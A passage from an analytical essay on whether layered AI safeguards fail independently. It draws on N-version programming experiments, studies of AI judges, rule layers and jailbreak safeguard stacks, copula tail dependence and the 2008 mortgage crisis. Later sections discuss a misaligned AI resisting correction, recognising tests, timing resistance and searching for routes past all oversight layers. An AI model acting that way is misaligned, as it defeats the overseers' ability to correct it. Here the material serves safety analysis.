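Evidence on the model's practical usefulness is mixed. Perneger showed the drawing, without text, to health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model. As Larouzee and Le Coze report, they knew that a slice was a barrier and a hole a failure, but only half understood the arrow as a path towards harm, and only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. Most thought that mending a hole would make the system safer, but few thought that adding a barrier would. Perneger warned that people use the model's name without realising that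 its meaning varies from one person to the next. Two readers of the same AI safety plan with three slices could make different assumptions about the holes and reach estimates of the combined risk that differ by a factor of a hundred.

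## Do layers built differently fail separately?

Nancy Leveson, who objects that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers, tested the same assumption on software in the 1980s. Engineers then had high hopes for multi-version programming (also called N-version programming), in which several people write the same program separately, a computer runs every version on each input, and the majority decides the output. A mistake doesn't affect the output unless most versions make it on the same input. Engineers usually calculated the system's reliability by assuming that the versions would fail independently.

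### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, gave one specification to 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a version without communicating with the others. The program had to decide from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor, by checking fifteen geometric conditions. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs, and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 yes-or-no outputs differed from a reference program's.

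If the versions fail independently, their individual failure rates determine the chance that two or more fail on the same input. This equals 1 minus the chance that none or exactly one of them fails. Knight and Leveson found far more shared failures than this calculation predicts, and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for the problem they set.

The individual versions were extremely reliable, so the shared failures did not come from careless work. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found that a few types of fault, mostly in the geometric calculations, accounted for most of the coincident failures. It concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent such failures. Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of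 the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had described it inaccurately, and that it examined one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. The experiment therefore leaves open whether voting is worthwhile when failures overlap.

### Why separate work still fails together

Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 why versions can fail together even if the programmers never influence one another. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ, the difficulty of an input, be the fraction of all the programs people might write to the specification that would fail on it. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ × θ. Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of θ², which always equals the square of the average plus the variance:

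P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose 20% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 40% of the hard inputs and 2.5% of the rest, or 10% overall. Out of 1,000 inputs, two versions both fail on 32 of the 200 hard ones (200 × 0.4²) and about 0.5 of the 800 easy ones. They fail together 3.25% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. The extra 2.25 percentage points are the variance of the failure probability across inputs. Three versions all fail on 1.28% of inputs, about 13 times the 0.1% that the product rule gives.

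The variance in difficulty across inputs can't be negative, so on average, versions produced by the same process can't fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. They match independence only if every input is equally hard. The hidden flaw in the earlier example of three strategies raises the rate of joint failure in the same way, with flawed systems in place of hard inputs.

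### Methods chosen to differ

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions produced by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, and what matters is whether the inputs that are hard for one are also hard for the other:

P(both fail) = (average θ for method A) × (average θ for method B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to find the same inputs hard, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the pair does better than independence. Suppose both methods have the failure rates in the example above, and only the overlap between their hard inputs changes:

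| Overlap between the two sets of hard inputs | Chance that both versions fail |
|---|---|
| Complete | 3.25% |
| One in five of A's hard inputs is also hard for B | 1.00% |
| None | 0.44% |

Since 20% of inputs are hard for each method, chance alone would make one in five of the inputs that are hard for one method hard for the other too. If people could find methods with less overlap, using two together would protect better than the product rule predicts. This would happen, for example, if an AI system's open resistance gave it away at the next staged check.

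Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the covariance formula to AI models that write software, defend it and look for flaws in it. He notes that software standards count a checker as independent if it has separate staff, management and funding. Two organisations can meet that standard while using the same AI model, or models trained on the same public code. Ghanem expects their checks to share blind spots, but acknowledges that nobody has measured this directly across all three roles.

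### Programs written by AI

Because AI can write many versions of a program cheaply, researchers have returned to Knight and Leveson's question. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated their experiment with the original specification, using 69 configurations of five coding tools, 23 AI models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases and were then tested on a million random inputs.

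Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. That ratio of 3.7 understates the overlap because roughly three-quarters of the expected coincidences involve one poor version, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Another 27 versions never failed. Within each programming language, at least two versions failed together on 419 inputs, compared with 24 expected for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

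Changing the language or the tool often did not change which inputs a program failed on. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of versions written in different languages, where both versions had failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common cause was a mistake in two of the fifteen conditions, which require the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, and one pair of conditions about angles was ambiguous, but the circle mistake looks more like a shortcut that many models share.

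Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. But the groups that did fail did so on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. Voting almost completely removed the rare mistakes but had no effect on the common one. If the versions had failed independently, the average group would have failed on less than one of the million inputs.

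Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covering 224 programming problems, five languages, three ways of phrasing the request and twelve AI models, most of them small or fairly old. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. In 65.9% of pairs, the two programs shared significantly more failures than they would if they failed independently. On unusual inputs, such as those of the maximum allowed size, the figure was 71.8%.

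Nogueira and colleagues also compared the benefit of voting with what it would be if programs failed independently. A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, a vote among three 90% and a vote among five 91%. These gains were 43% and 44% of what independent programs would have provided. When all the programs came from the same model, these shares fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the wording of the request had almost no effect, so asking one model the same question in several ways is a poor substitute for using different models.

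Majority voting needs more successes than the correction strategies, where one success prevents the disaster. A group of three versions gives the wrong output if two of them fail together, so its error rate depends directly on how often pairs of versions fail together. Experiments on AI safeguards are closer to the correction strategies, because a harmful action usually has to pass every safeguard.

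### Fixed rules and AI judges

An AI agent can delete files or publish a password with one command, so some developers check each action before the agent carries it out. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested two kinds of check on 1,119 actions that people or AI models had written and labelled. One was a fixed layer of 174 rules, each looking for a pattern in the action's text. The other used AI judges, chat models that read the action and decide whether to allow it. The labels marked 560 actions for blocking, and a check misses when it lets one through.

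| Pair of checks | Individual miss rates | Predicted joint misses under independence | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

These counts also give the conditional failure probabilities that the chain rule needs. When one of the two judges missed a dangerous action, the other missed it too 49% of the time. When a judge missed one, the fixed rules missed it 12% of the time, about the same as their overall miss rate. A third judge from the same company added very little, because it missed 26 of the 29 dangerous actions (90%) that the other two had both missed, compared with 17% of dangerous actions overall.

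Yang summarises such results by asking how many independent layers would give the observed joint miss rate. If each of n independent layers misses a fraction g of dangerous actions, all of them miss with probability gⁿ. Solving for n gives

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The two judges count as 1.32 layers and the fixed rules plus a judge as 2.06. Yang calls these "multiplication-equivalent" layers. In the running example, three strategies that each fail 10% of the time count as 3 layers if they fail independently, about 2 under the beta-factor model with β = 10%, 1.5 with the hidden flaw, and 1 if they always fail together.

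The count can mislead when layers differ greatly in quality, because even layers that overlap completely then count as more than 1. Yang tested a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. Pairing the list with the judges gave counts of 1.91 to 1.97, which look almost independent, but the lowest possible counts for these pairs were 1.83 to 1.88. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible count beside each actual count.

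The count also measures overlap, not usefulness. A developer would do better to count the dangerous actions that a new layer stops and the existing layers miss. Yang found that extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but at least one judge in each group of three already caught every additional action the rules stopped.

Several conclusions changed depending on how "review" verdicts were counted. A check could return "review" to pass an action to a person, and one judge did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. That judge misses 1.4% of them if "review" counts as a catch, as in the table above, and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. When "review" counts as a miss, any two of the four judges count as 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the fixed rules plus one judge count as 1.86 to 2.09. Either way, the fixed rules plus one judge count as more layers than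 two judges do. This also held when Yang added a judge from a third company, since AI models from different companies tend to make similar errors. For a staged check that refers doubtful cases to people, the right way to count "review" depends on whether those people act.

The evidence that the rule layer fails nearly independently is thin. Only seven dangerous actions in the table got past both the rules and the judge. Yang formally tested whether the link between their failures was small enough to ignore, but the data could not establish that it was. He concludes only that he detected no link, not that none exists. Yang also developed the rule layer, and all three main collections of actions came from that project. On a collection from another team, where every check missed most of the dangerous actions, the failures of the rule-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap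 and independence.

### From phi to joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, state the exact link between the phi correlation and the chance that two layers fail together. If the layers fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂,

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The term before the plus sign is the product rule, and the term after it is what overlap adds. Yang's two judges have a phi of about 0.43, so they both miss 0.011 + 0.43 × 0.094 of dangerous actions, or 5.2%. In the example of hard and easy inputs, overlap adds exactly the variance of difficulty, 0.0225, so phi is 0.0225/0.09, or 0.25.

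As with the beta factor, the same phi raises the joint failure rate by a larger factor when the layers are more reliable. With a phi of 0.05, two layers that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1.45% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. If each fails only 1% of the time, the joint rate rises from 0.01% to about 0.06%, a sixfold increase.

Two layers with different failure rates can't have a phi (the correlation between their failures) of 1. If one layer fails 10% of the time and the other 50%, phi is at most 0.33, even if the worse layer fails every time the better one does. Comparing raw phi values across such pairs can therefore make complete overlap look modest, so Yang divides phi by its maximum.

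### Three meanings of correlated safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "correlated safeguards" can refer to three different quantities, and acknowledge that an earlier version of their own work confused the two that compare individual safeguards:

- Shared vulnerability: the same harmful requests eventually succeed against each safeguard when an adversary works on each one separately.
- Joint failure: two safeguards fail on the same input. This is the quantity in the phi formula.
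- Failure of the assembled stack: an adversary who faces all the safeguards at once gets through.

None of these three measures can stand in for another. For example, two safeguards might both be vulnerable on every topic, but each to differently worded inputs that the other would catch. The researchers measured all three with seven safeguards for AI chat models, including filters, a separate guard model that classifies requests and answers, and two probes that read the protected model's internal activity. Their main tests used 100 harmful requests and Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is easy to attack.

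The fifteen pairs that excluded the guard model had phi values from 0.49 to 0.65 for shared vulnerability. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same test twice with no safeguard, and those two runs agreed with a phi of 0.62. Only five pairs exceeded that, by at most 0.026, which is well within the uncertainty. Some requests succeed more often than others whatever safeguard is present, and the data can't show that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond that.

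Measuring joint failure on the same input gave an even more misleading figure. One filter and one probe had a phi of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 test inputs. Both passed on the model's own answer every time, so each also had a phi of 1 with the unprotected model. A very high correlation can mean that two safeguards share a flaw, or only that neither did anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison, which takes little effort and would catch the error.

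The safeguards gave less protection together than their separate results suggested. Without any safeguard, 74% of attempts succeeded. Multiplying the success rates against the six safeguards other than the guard model gives 14%. Counting only the requests that succeeded against every one of the six when tested separately gives 47%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the six together, 57% succeeded, compared with 65% against the best one alone, so combining them added much less protection than either calculation predicted. Adding the guard model reduced the figure to about 2%, but nearly all of that reduction came from the guard, which let through only 3% on its own. Against a different adversary, the guard let through 19%.

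Combining safeguards also made the system less useful to ordinary users. All seven together refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no safeguard refused alone. Testing each part separately would miss this effect, as it would miss the out-of-date archive in the hospital example.

### Hard cases or shared blind spots

Two judges can miss the same actions because the actions are hard for any check to catch, or because the judges share a blind spot. The chance that both miss is the same in either case, but replacing one judge with another kind of check would fix a shared blind spot and do little about actions that are hard for any check.

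The usual way to separate the explanations is to compare only cases that are about equally hard. If the link between the two checks then disappears, difficulty explains it. Yang measured an action's difficulty by how many checks outside the pair being compared missed it. When those checks were the other two judges, difficulty explained 54% or 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how he counted "review". When he added the fixed rules to the measure, difficulty explained 32% or 48%.

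Each measure of difficulty can mislead in its own way. Suppose all the judges overlook a certain kind of change to access permissions. A measure based only on judges would rate those actions as hard, so the analysis would attribute the judges' shared blind spot to difficulty, even though a rule that mentioned the permission would have caught the actions. Adding the fixed rules to the measure helps with this, but their misses reveal little about what is hard for a judge, so they make the measure less precise and leave more of the link unexplained. Yang concludes that his data can't determine how much of the link difficulty explains.

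Alotaibi and Ahmed avoid part of this problem by measuring difficulty on the model with no safeguard. Controlling for difficulty measured this way removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards for Vicuna but only 34% for Llama-2, which refuses harmful requests more readily. The test still can't rule out a shared mechanism, because all seven safeguards protect the same model and several depend on its behaviour. Testing for a shared mechanism would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards fixed and the requests and grading comparable.

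Ghanem proposes a ratio that might help when one AI checks what another has built. It divides the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on planted flaws from elsewhere. If a checker misses 30% of the builder's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, which suggests a shared blind spot. But the builder's flaws may also be subtler than the planted ones, and then any checker would have a ratio above 1, even one without a shared blind spot. A fair comparison would need flaws of equal difficulty, which raises the same measurement problem.

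Eckhardt and Lee's model may make the two explanations seem more distinct than they are. In the model, an input's difficulty depends on how the programs are written, which is why Littlewood and Miller could give each method its own difficulties. An action that is hard for every AI judge to assess may be easy for a rule. When a safety team says that two checks failed together because a case was hard, it can ask which methods the case would have been hard for.

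### From filters and judges to correction strategies

Of the three strategies, staged scaling is the most similar to these experiments, because its checks are largely tests, which developers increasingly have AI models grade. Two rounds of grading by similar models should probably count for much less than two layers. The experiments are less relevant to corrigibility, which depends on how a system behaves when people try to change it. None of the safeguards were tested on a system that was resisting correction. The experiments still have some relevance, because corrigibility requires overseers to notice flaws, and overseers may use AI judges for that.

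Reversibility could resemble the fixed rules if staff withdraw a system by a procedure that needs no AI judgement. But someone must first notice that the system needs to be withdrawn. If an AI judge does this, and it is similar to the judges behind the staged checks, the procedure's independence helps little when the judges fail.

The difference could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that corrigibility fails 10% of the time and that staged scaling then fails as often as Yang's second judge did after the first had missed, 49%. If reversibility then fails as often as the third judge, which missed 90% of the actions the first two had missed, all three strategies fail 4.4% of the time. That is probably somewhat high, because the third judge was also the weakest on its own. If reversibility instead fails as often as the fixed rules did after the judges had missed, all three fail about 0.5%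 of the time. That estimate rests on few cases. Under Yang's stricter count, the rules failed to stop 2 of the 19 dangerous actions that all four judges had failed to stop, so one more miss by the rules would raise it by half.

A different method helps only if it works on the cases that arise. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in the collection of cloud and identity actions, which their developer had not designed them for. If reversibility failed that often in the illustration, the combined figure would be 2.6%. A withdrawal procedure that staff wrote for today's systems may do no better with a much more capable system, even if the procedure has little in common with the other strategies.

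The actions in Yang's study also did not adapt to the checks. He warns that a score near 2 does not protect a developer from an attacker who looks for actions that all the checks miss. A misaligned AI system could do that, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of an assembled stack show how much worse the result can be when an adversary faces all the layers together. Their adversary worked on one request at a time, but corrigibility, staged scaling and reversibility operate over months, long enough for a system to learn from a failed attempt at correction.

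Finally, different methods can share a specification. The programs in different languages failed together because many of them used the same wrong circle for the same written condition. Ghanem notes that a product can pass every check against a wrong specification and still be unsafe. If overseers, staged checks and withdrawal plans all rely on one definition of dangerous behaviour, an AI system whose behaviour falls outside that definition could pass all three, even if people carried out one of them entirely by hand.

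## What if the layers fail together only in extreme conditions?

An experiment can reveal shared failures only on the kinds of cases it includes. Knight and Leveson used random inputs, and Yang used actions that people or AI models had written in advance. Layers could fail independently on almost all such cases and still fail together under much harsher conditions. Something similar happens in nuclear plants. In the figures that Wishart and colleagues reviewed, components shared a far larger proportion of their failures under extreme environmental stress than on average.

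### One demand in a hundred

Suppose that 1% of demands arise in extreme conditions, and that each correction strategy then fails 90% of the time. On the other 99% of demands, each fails about 9.2% of the time. Within each kind of condition, the failures are independent. Each strategy's overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.092, or 10%, as in the running example. Out of 10,000 demands:

| | Extreme conditions (100) | Ordinary conditions (9,900) | Total |
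|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility fails | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Staged scaling fails as well | 81 | 84 | 165 |
| Reversibility fails as well | 73 | 8 | 81 |

All three strategies fail together on 0.8% of demands, eight times the rate expected if their failures were independent, and on 73% of the extreme demands. Yet the phi correlation between any two strategies is only 0.07. In the hidden-flaw example it was 0.44, which an analyst would easily notice.

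A developer who tests only in ordinary conditions will find no correlation between the layers' failures, except by chance, however many tests it runs. It would estimate the chance that all three layers fail together at 0.092³, or 0.08%, which is a tenth of the true figure. Randomly sampling demands of every kind would work better, but the developer would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of including at least one extreme case.

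Ordinary improvements barely reduce this risk. If the developer halved each strategy's failure rate in ordinary conditions, each would fail about 5.5% of the time overall instead of 10%, but all three would still fail together on 0.74% of demands. Adding a fourth strategy of the same kind instead would bring the figure to 0.66%. If the reversal procedure failed 10% of the time in all conditions, including extreme ones, the figure would be 0.16%, even though the procedure's overall failure rate would not change.

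### The tail-dependence coefficient

Statisticians measure this kind of overlap with the tail-dependence coefficient. A yes-or-no failure record has no extremes, so imagine that engineers could score how much strain each layer is under on each demand, and that a layer fails when the strain passes some limit. Take the demands on which the first layer is in its worst 5%, and ask how often the second layer is in its own worst 5%. Repeat this for the worst 1%, the worst 0.1% and so on. The coefficient, λ (lambda), is the value that the answers approach:

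λ = limit, as u shrinks to 0, of P(second layer is in its worst u, given that the first is in its worst u)

If the layers are independent, the chance is u, so λ is 0. If they are always at their worst together, λ is 1.

The value of λ depends on how the strains line up, not on how large they usually are. A copula describes only how they line up. Given the chance that each layer is in some bad range, it supplies the chance that both are. The simplest copula is the product rule, which multiplies the two chances. The copula for complete overlap takes the smaller of the two. For two layers that each fail 10% of the time, the first gives a 1% chance that both fail and the second gives 10%. Analysts can choose among many copulas in between.

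The Gaussian copula comes from the bell curve, and its only setting for a pair of layers is their correlation. Its λ is 0 for any correlation below 1. To see why, suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the first layer's strain is 3 standard deviations above average. The second layer's strain is then expected to be 1.5 above average, with a smaller standard deviation of about 0.87, so matching the first would take a value 1.7 of these smaller standard deviations higher than expected. If the first layer's strain is 6 standard deviations above average, the gap grows to 3.5 of the smaller ones, and a match becomes very unlikely.

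*The t Copula and Related Copulas* (Demarta and McNeil, 2005) examines how the Student t copula behaves at the extremes. This copula starts from the same bell curves but multiplies both layers' strains by one shared random number. That number is usually moderate and occasionally large, as when everything is harder at once. A second setting, the degrees of freedom, controls how often it is large, with fewer degrees of freedom producing more frequent extremes. The second layer's spread widens as the first layer's strain grows, so the gap levels off. With four degrees of freedom, λ is about 0.25 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 0.08 even at a correlation of 0.

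| How extreme | Chance that the second layer is there too, Gaussian copula | Same chance, t copula with four degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% of demands | 24% | 34% |
| Worst 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Worst 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit (λ) | 0% | 25% |

Both copulas in the table have a correlation of 0.5. A λ of 0 does not imply independence, as *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* explains. In the worst 0.1% of demands, the Gaussian figure of 5% is still about 50 times the figure under independence.

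The choice of copula also affects whether the shared fraction of failures stays constant as layers improve, a question Littlewood left open. A more reliable layer fails only under more extreme strain, which corresponds to moving down the table. Under the Gaussian copula, most of the overlap then disappears. Under the t copula, about a quarter of each layer's failures remain shared with the other layer however reliable the two become, so λ acts much like β for a pair of very reliable layers.

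The two possibilities are hard to tell apart in ordinary data. *The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) compared 5,000 points drawn from a Gaussian copula with 5,000 from a Gumbel copula, which has tail dependence. In both samples, each variable followed the same bell curve and the correlation was about 0.7. Both variables were above 2 standard deviations in 43 of the Gaussian points and 70 of the Gumbel points, and above 3 in one Gaussian point and five Gumbel points. With only 200 points in each sample, the expected counts above 2 would be about 1.7 and 2.8, too close to tell the copulas apart.

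Nobody has a strain score for corrigibility, staged scaling or reversibility, so λ can't be calculated for them. But an analyst who estimates a combined failure rate from a correlation has to assume how the strategies fail together in extreme conditions. If each strategy fails 10% of the time and every pair has a phi of 0.07, a Gaussian copula gives a 0.38% chance that all three fail. The example with 1% extreme conditions has the same failure rates and phi, but its chance that all three fail is more than twice as high.

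### Mortgage credit before 2008

Banks made this assumption on a large scale before the financial crisis. They pooled mortgages and other loans and sold claims on the pool in slices, an arrangement known as a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). Losses fell first on the riskiest slice. Holders of the senior slice, typically about 80% of the pool's value, lost money only after roughly 20% of the pool had defaulted, so their safety depended on the loans not defaulting together.

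Donnelly and Embrechts illustrate the effect of correlation with a pool of 125 bonds. The first slice of the pool absorbs the first three defaults, the second absorbs the next three, and the third absorbs the three after that. As the bonds become more correlated, the first slice's expected loss falls and the third slice's rises. People who rely on layers are like holders of the third slice, who lose money only if more than six bonds default.

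In 2000 David Li published a method for modelling such defaults with copulas, and the industry adopted its Gaussian version. *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) traced the history of these models through documents and 114 interviews with market participants. Participants used the models to estimate the probability of different levels of loss on a pool. The Gaussian version was quick and needed only one number, a correlation that users assumed was the same for every pair of loans. By the end of 2004, all three main credit rating agencies had adopted it.

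Donnelly and Embrechts criticise the Gaussian copula model mainly because it treats extreme events as nearly independent, whereas defaults cluster in a crisis. The model also left out the economic causes of default, so a firm could not easily use it to estimate the effect of a fall in house prices. When analysts calculated the correlation from market prices, they got a different value for each slice of the same pool, though a correct model would have given the same value for all of them. In May 2005, after an unexpected downgrade of Ford and General Motors, investors who had used the model to offset possible losses on one slice with gains on another lost money on both. The Wall Street Journal reported the model's limitations on its front page, but the industry kept using it.

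Writers disagree about how much the formula is to blame for the collapse. Salmon (2009) wrote in *Recipe for Disaster* that it helped cause the collapse, and that people largely ignored warnings about it because it was making them so much money. Donnelly and Embrechts think misused mathematics was at most part of the cause. They point to lenders who sold on their loans and so had less reason to check borrowers, rating agencies that advised on the products they rated, and a belief that house prices could only go up. But they say many companies would have avoided the senior slices if they had repeated the calculation with a Gumbel or t copula.

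That last remark is the most useful one for AI. The banks needed only to see that the answer changed a great deal when they replaced one convenient copula with another that fitted ordinary conditions about as well, even if they didn't know which copula was right. An analyst can run the same check on the three correction strategies in an afternoon.

### Where the comparison with mortgages breaks down

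In some ways the position with AI is worse. Banks could check their models against past defaults and market prices, but no such records or prices exist for the correction strategies. A misaligned AI system might also behave well in ordinary conditions and resist correction only when it expected to succeed, whereas homeowners don't time their defaults to do the most harm. The system's choice of timing would then make the failures cluster in extreme conditions.

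In another way, AI developers are better off than the banks were. Banks could not stop house prices in different cities from falling together, but developers design their own safeguards and can try to build at least one that holds in extreme conditions. The three strategies are also far less alike than the loans in a pool, so a single correlation for every pair suits them less well, and there is more reason to hope that some pairs are only weakly correlated.

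The mortgage case also casts doubt on the worked example's assumption that extreme conditions arise on 1% of demands. In *Actuaries slam mortgage risk models*, the reinsurance executive David Ingram denies that the crisis was a one-in-a-hundred or one-in-a-thousand event. He says that issuing and securitising such mortgages "was tried once and it failed out of the box". A new practice has no long record to show that extreme conditions are rare. If they arise on 5% of demands, all three strategies fail together on 3.7% of demands, and if they arise on 20%, all three fail together on 14.6%.

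The average over demands may be the wrong number to use for the first critical try. If that try involves a system much more capable than any before it, it is an extreme case, and under the example's assumptions the chance that all three strategies fail is 73%, not the average of 0.8%.

### What would count as extreme for AI

A sudden jump in capability is one condition that could make the layers fail together. Dung and Mai judged most of the alignment techniques they examined to be vulnerable to such a jump, and a system that could outwit its overseers might also pass staged checks and avoid being withdrawn. Staged tests can test for this only if capability increases in small steps. If one training run produces a much larger gain than expected, the checks on the previous system will have tested only ordinary conditions.

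A system that recognises tests is harder to deal with. The extreme condition is then the system's confidence that nobody is testing it, which never occurs in a test it recognises, so running more of these tests doesn't help. The condition isn't necessarily rare, since it might hold for much of the system's ordinary use. Test results would look the same whether it applied to 1% of real demands or 20%. Tests that the system can't tell from real use would sample the condition, so it is useful to track whether models recognise tests, as OpenAI's training guidelines recommend, even though tracking alone doesn't fix the problem.

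Deploying an AI system in many places at once could also defeat all three strategies. Staff who can withdraw the system from one hospital in ten minutes may not be able to withdraw it from 5,000 organisations on the same day, particularly if those organisations have dismissed the people who used to do the work. Copies of one model can fail at the same moment, which would overload the staff who correct them. A developer can test some of these conditions by widening access in steps and rehearsing a large withdrawal, but it can't easily rehearse several companies' systems failing at once.

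### Reaching extreme conditions gradually

The main reply to this argument is that conditions may become extreme gradually. Christiano expects capability to rise gradually, and if he is right, a developer will face moderately harsh conditions before the worst ones. Each strategy's own failure rate would rise first, so the developer could notice the problem before all three strategies failed together.

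Suppose each strategy fails 40% of the time at some intermediate stage. In just 20 trials of one strategy at that stage, the developer would see five or more failures about 95% of the time, compared with about 3% of the time if the failure rate were still 9.2%. The developer would need to run these trials before relying on the strategies at that stage, because all three would fail together on 6.4% of real demands.

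This reply seems right, and it is a good argument for small steps. But it works only if the intermediate stage lasts long enough for somebody to run the trials, the trials reproduce the harsher conditions, and people act on the results. The events of May 2005 were a moderately extreme case of this kind. They came more than a year before mortgage defaults began to rise, but they changed little.

The reply also works better for some extremes than for others. Deployment usually spreads over months, and a developer can measure how withdrawal slows as the number of users grows. A system's ability to recognize tests may also develop gradually, but as it improves, the system's failure rate in tests could stay flat or even fall while its failure rate in use rises.

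## Does dependence grow as AI systems become more capable?

Greater capability could weaken the three correction strategies by making each one fail more often or by making their failures more closely linked. Either effect can occur without the other.

If a more capable system raises each strategy's failure rate from 10% to 30% and the failures stay independent, all three strategies fail together on 2.7% of demands instead of 0.1%. Joint failure is then 27 times as likely, but dependence has not grown, because staged scaling fails no more often after corrigibility has failed than on any other demand. Dependence would grow if β rose from 0 to 10%, even if each strategy still failed on 10% of demands.

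| | Each strategy fails | Staging fails, given that corrigibility has failed | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Higher failure rates only | 30% | 30% | 2.7% |
| Closer links only | 10% | 18% | 1.07% |
| Both | 30% | 34% | 5.0% |

A developer needs stronger strategies if its current ones have weakened, but less similar ones if their failures have become correlated. Mixing old and new records can make it hard to tell which problem the developer has. For example, suppose two strategies each fail 10% of the time in the old records and 30% of the time in the new ones. If half the records come from each period, the phi correlation is 0.06, even though the failures were independent within each period.

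### Why the links might tighten

Unlike a diesel generator, a capable AI system that opposed correction could search for a weakness shared by the strategies meant to correct it. In the running example with β at 10%, all three strategies fail on about 1.07% of demands. If each demand is one route by which a system might escape correction, a system that took a route at random would succeed about 1.07% of the time, but one that could examine 100 routes unnoticed would find at least one open route 66% of the time.

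Independence would help, but less than the product rule suggests. If the three strategies' weaknesses were unrelated, 0.1% of routes would be open, and the same search would find one 9.5% of the time. A system that acted only after finding an open route would defeat all three strategies whenever it acted, so the staging and reversal terms in the chain would both be 100%.

Some critics of defence in depth argue that one very strong layer can be better than many weak ones, because a sufficiently skilled attacker gets past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. That seems right when the same skill defeats every layer. It is less clear when a layer depends on something the AI system can't influence, such as staff with physical control of the computers.

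The strategies may also come to rely on AI to operate. One AI model might write the tests for the next step in scaling, watch for resistance to correction and track the copies that staff would have to withdraw. A blind spot in that model would then weaken all three strategies. Ghanem expects AI tools with shared origins to share blind spots, and adds that a person who reads an AI's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it.

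Models that recognise tests could cause the strategies to fail together, as already described. So could models whose written reasoning reveals less of what they are doing, because overseers would have less to act on before and after deployment. OpenAI's training guidelines address both traits but don't establish how often these traits would cause the strategies to fail together.

Models from different developers may also become more alike as they improve, which would make them less useful as checks on one another. This is the only one of these mechanisms that researchers have measured at scale.

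### Do more capable models make the same mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the comparison has to allow for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

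The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that each answer 80% of ten-option questions correctly would both be right on 64% of them and choose the same wrong answer on another 0.4%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.30. Goel and colleagues also use the probability a model gives to each option, so a confident choice counts for more than a near tie.

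Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. They don't claim to know the cause, and their data cover only multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). A developer that graded its staged checks with a model similar to the one being tested could therefore get lenient grades where the two models shared a misconception.

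In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

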